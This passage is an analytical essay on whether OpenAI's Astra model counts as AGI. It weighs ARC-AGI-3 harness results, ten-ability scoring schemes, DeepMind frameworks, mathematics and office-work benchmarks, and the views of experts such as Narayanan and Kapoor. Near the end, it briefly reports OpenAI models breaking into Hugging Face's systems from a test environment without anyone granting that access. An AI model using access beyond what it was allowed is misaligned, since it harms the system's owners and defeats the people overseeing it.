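Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning set to "none", Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did at full effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, presumably because Astra didn't have to work the same things out again.

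The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models because Astra was tested with the same minimal setup as every other company's model. OpenAI's results table sets 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI did disclose its choice of harness in a footnote, where it said the changes matched real-world performance better and did not specifically target this test.

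The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with the memory its customers can give it. That is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, because nobody uses a bare model. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what others have built around it. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

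The drawback matters because others can build harnesses too. According to TNW, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness Nvidia made. If a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, Nvidia's combination of model and harness would have about as good a claim as OpenAI's.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting actions. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the foundation set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games, and now accepts that it was wrong.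 People are still far cheaper, as the foundation paid them roughly $13 per game attempted.

Astra did well on the "as efficiently" part of the definition, at least when efficiency is measured in actions. The harder part is "any skill", since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and most of life has neither. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not prove AGI, so it didn't make up that reason afterwards to avoid calling Astra AGI. A very low score would have been good evidence that Astra wasn't AGI by the foundation's definition, but a very high score only means that evidence is absent.

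Companies also have some freedom to choose which scores they publish. OpenAI reports the best result at any level of effort. The draft it sent to journalists listed 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the foundation's result at maximum effort, while the published post used the slightly higher score from high effort. The choice of effort level hardly matters in the Provider Adapter, where the scores are close together, but in the Standard harness it could have changed the figure by 45 points.

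Five other numbers in the launch post changed after publication, according to Forlini's reporting in Fortune, relayed by TNW. One was Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more forgiving, since scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would be useful whichever view of OpenAI is right.

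### Ten abilities in one total

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of ability, while the ten-ability scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues tries to cover the whole mind. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and AGI is set at 100. They gave GPT-4, from 2023, 27%. For GPT-5, from 2025, their paper lists both 58% and 57%, because working memory gets 5 points in the summary table but only 4 in the detailed breakdown. The project's website uses 57%.

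A single total can't show how unevenly GPT-5 scored. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, and none for storing new long-term memories.

Suppose that one system scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage, while another scores 9 on all ten. Their totals are the same:

- 9 × 10 + 0 = 90
- 10 × 9 = 90

The second system is slightly worse than a well-educated adult at everything. The first would be an excellent colleague for a day, but somebody would have to explain the job to it again the next morning. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would still give the second system 9 out of 10 but would give the first 0. Adding the scores assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, while multiplying them assumes that every ability is indispensable, and neither method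 is the only correct one. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of a 90% system with "amnesia" and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

A successor to GPT-5 could make no progress on what Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck and still raise the score from 57% to 90% by closing all the other gaps.

Astra has no official total score. The Hendrycks and colleagues website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone could work out a score by hand, since the scheme is a list of tasks, but two graders might well disagree by more than a point.

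Some of Astra's published results suggest where it would score higher than GPT-5. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. On a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, which is a big improvement but still a poor result for anyone relying on the answers. On OpenAI's tests of finding details in very long texts, Astra scored 96% or more.

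Memory storage is harder to judge. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes when a session outgrows its working memory, and search earlier parts of the session. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class some of this as a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to compensate for a weakness. They argue that such workarounds use a lot of computing power and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. One could test this by giving Astra a month-long job and checking whether it is better at the job by the end.

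### Google DeepMind's unfinished test

The newer framework from Burnell and colleagues gives a separate percentile for each of its ten faculties instead of a total score. Under this framework, the tasks should be secret, an outside party should audit them, and people should work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same tools. By that standard, the version of ARC-AGI-3 in which Astra could also write and run its own code wasn't a fair comparison, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize makes the same point.

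A company could make a checkable claim in these terms, such as "our system beats the median adult on all ten faculties". But nobody can test such a claim yet. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues don't think existing tests are good enough to produce real ones. In March 2026 Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where they found the largest gaps in existing tests, which were learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by a winner called zxsimon, describes building a set of games to test executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. Companies were already arguing about whether they had AGI while volunteers were still writing these tests.

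Google DeepMind's older scheme of levels does give a rating, though that rating is now dated. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the scheme's 2025 update rated existing systems as "emerging" AGI, below "competent".

### The evidence for Astra

Astra's case is strongest in mathematics. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years. Very few people could produce either result, so this is serious evidence under any definition of AGI that gives a lot of weight to one outstanding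 ability. It doesn't raise the score on the ten-ability list, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

Brockman put more emphasis on computer use, where Astra's lead was smaller. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks in ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. If computer use at Astra's level marks the start of an AGI era, Anthropic, which avoids the term, had already come within 2.4 percentage points of that level.

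The results for professional work are the most relevant to OpenAI's Charter, and they are mixed. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from its predecessor's 18.1%, but it still did not complete most of the test. In the launch post, a research chief at the legal software company Harvey said that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", but his firm builds products on such models.

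TNW reports less favorable results from Artificial Analysis, whose tests showed Astra gaining about 80 Elo points over its predecessor on long office projects but losing about as many on a test that weights tasks by their economic importance. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and an 80-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win about 61% of the time. Anyone arguing that Astra had just met an economic definition of AGI would have to explain why it seemed to do worse than its predecessor on the second test. But one benchmark can be unrepresentative, and none of these results compares Astra with people doing the same jobs.

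### What the specialists made of it

Toby Walsh, a scientist at UNSW, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", the ability to adapt to new problems. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". He seems right, though his argument doesn't rule out a battery of tests.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that a high score can establish strong performance on a benchmark, but can't by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. Testers first have to say what they are measuring and why the tasks represent it. She also thinks that the Charter's phrase "economically valuable" rests on an unstated value judgement, since what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. For example, if a country doubled nurses' pay, an unchanged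 system that can't nurse would be further from AGI on a definition weighted by wages.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". According to Bauschard, Knoop thinks the main thing missing is invention. Astra can make sense of an unfamiliar world and pursue goals inside it, but nobody has shown that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes, and the next version of the test will focus on that ability. The prime-number results make this ability harder to assess, because they are new mathematics but improve answers to questions that people had already asked. Most adults never invent a research programme, so requiring one is a demanding test of *human-level* intelligence.

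Forrester, a consultancy, accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts in this way. Its main example is Gary Marcus, who co-authored the ten-ability definition but judged Astra by ten criteria of his own, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. Forrester, which sells advice to companies worried about AGI, itself calls Astra AGI, though "just barely competent". It deserves some credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before the launch. But by its own account, Astra barely passes two of the three criteria, learning and tool-building, and is weak on the third, collaboration. Forrester adds that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". Its first stage of AGI also requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is an odd standard for general intelligence.

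These experts mostly agree about what Astra can do. Forrester and Knoop, for instance, both accept the ARC-AGI-3 results but draw opposite conclusions from them. More testing would help resolve the disagreement only if the experts first agreed on what result would count as a pass.

### The argument that human-level AI came earlier

Months before Astra, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing models were already AGI. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, a specialist in data science and policy. According to a summary by the university's Erika Johnson, they argue that people hold machines to standards they don't apply to each other. No individual human is right about everything, masters every field or makes revolutionary discoveries on demand, yet we still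 regard people as generally intelligent.

They propose to judge machines as we judge people, by accumulating evidence, which they sort into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test run by another group at the university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary science, which few humans achieve. They think models have passed the first two tiers and don't need to pass the third.

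Their replies to objections follow the same pattern. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking did physics with almost no use of his. They could answer the memory objection similarly. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories, but his scores on intelligence tests remained normal. I think this is a strong reply if the question is whether something is *intelligent*. It is much weaker if the question is whether it can do most people's jobs, because Molaison couldn't live independently.

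*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, draws a similar distinction when it complains that the four scholars slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. General intelligence is an ordinary notion that comes in degrees and applies to schoolchildren, while AGI has picked up expectations about autonomy and economic upheaval that the four deliberately set aside. A reader who keeps the two apart can accept nearly all of their argument and still deny that any company has what its charter promised.

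If they are right, AGI had arrived by the start of 2026 at the latest. That would be awkward for Brockman as well as the sceptics, because he thought people might date AGI to a model that came months later.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI, think all this effort goes into the wrong question. They published *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, when commentators were saying that another OpenAI model, o3, might be AGI. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and which changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to take longer.

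Their main reason is that inventions affect the economy only as people adopt them. Electricity and computers took decades to have their effects because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. A more capable model doesn't remove those steps. They also distinguish what a system can do, its capability, from what people let it do, its power. Society can keep withholding power however capable the systems become. Because AGI's effects depend so heavily on later choices, they conclude that people could recognise it only in retrospect. A company's declaration would therefore have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

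That last claim was too strong when they made it in May 2025, because a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could still have changed Microsoft's contractual rights. The claim has been closer to the truth since the two companies removed the clause that gave a declaration this effect.

The best reply to the economic argument comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who debated Narayanan in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan holds that adoption is slow because AI has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Cotra asked what would happen if models got much better at applying what they learn from areas with plentiful data to areas with little. A system that could learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a new employee would not need years of adjustment in each industry. There might then be a threshold after all, at the point where training a machine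 becomes easier than hiring a person.

Astra's results support the first half of this reply. ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns unfamiliar things, and scores jumped from 7.8% to 62.7% in one generation on the same harness. The second half has less support. The games are tidier than office work, and Astra completed well under half of AutomationBench. The sudden change in ability hasn't yet been shown to cause a sudden change in effects, though by early December Astra had been out for only three months, which is very little time for firms to reorganise.

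Narayanan and Kapoor's camp has also made checkable predictions. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) sets out forecasts that the camp shares with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI improving explosively. Both groups expected existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, but AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Several benchmarks had saturated by September 2026. The AutomationBench result fits the second forecast so far, though three years remain.

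The distinction between capability and power has held up less well this year. The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of the same view, is that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were in a test environment at the time, and nobody had decided to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a badly sealed test environment is a human design failure that OpenAI could fix, but the break-in still means that controlling deployment isn't enough. Cyberattacks are also an exception to slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an industry to reorganise.

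Some thresholds seem to be actionable. OpenAI delayed work and restricted customers' access when it decided that Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, but Brockman's belief that AGI had arrived prompted no comparable step. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this possibility. They admit that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might bring real discontinuities, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture the ability to self-improve, so a system could meet one without having that ability, or the reverse.
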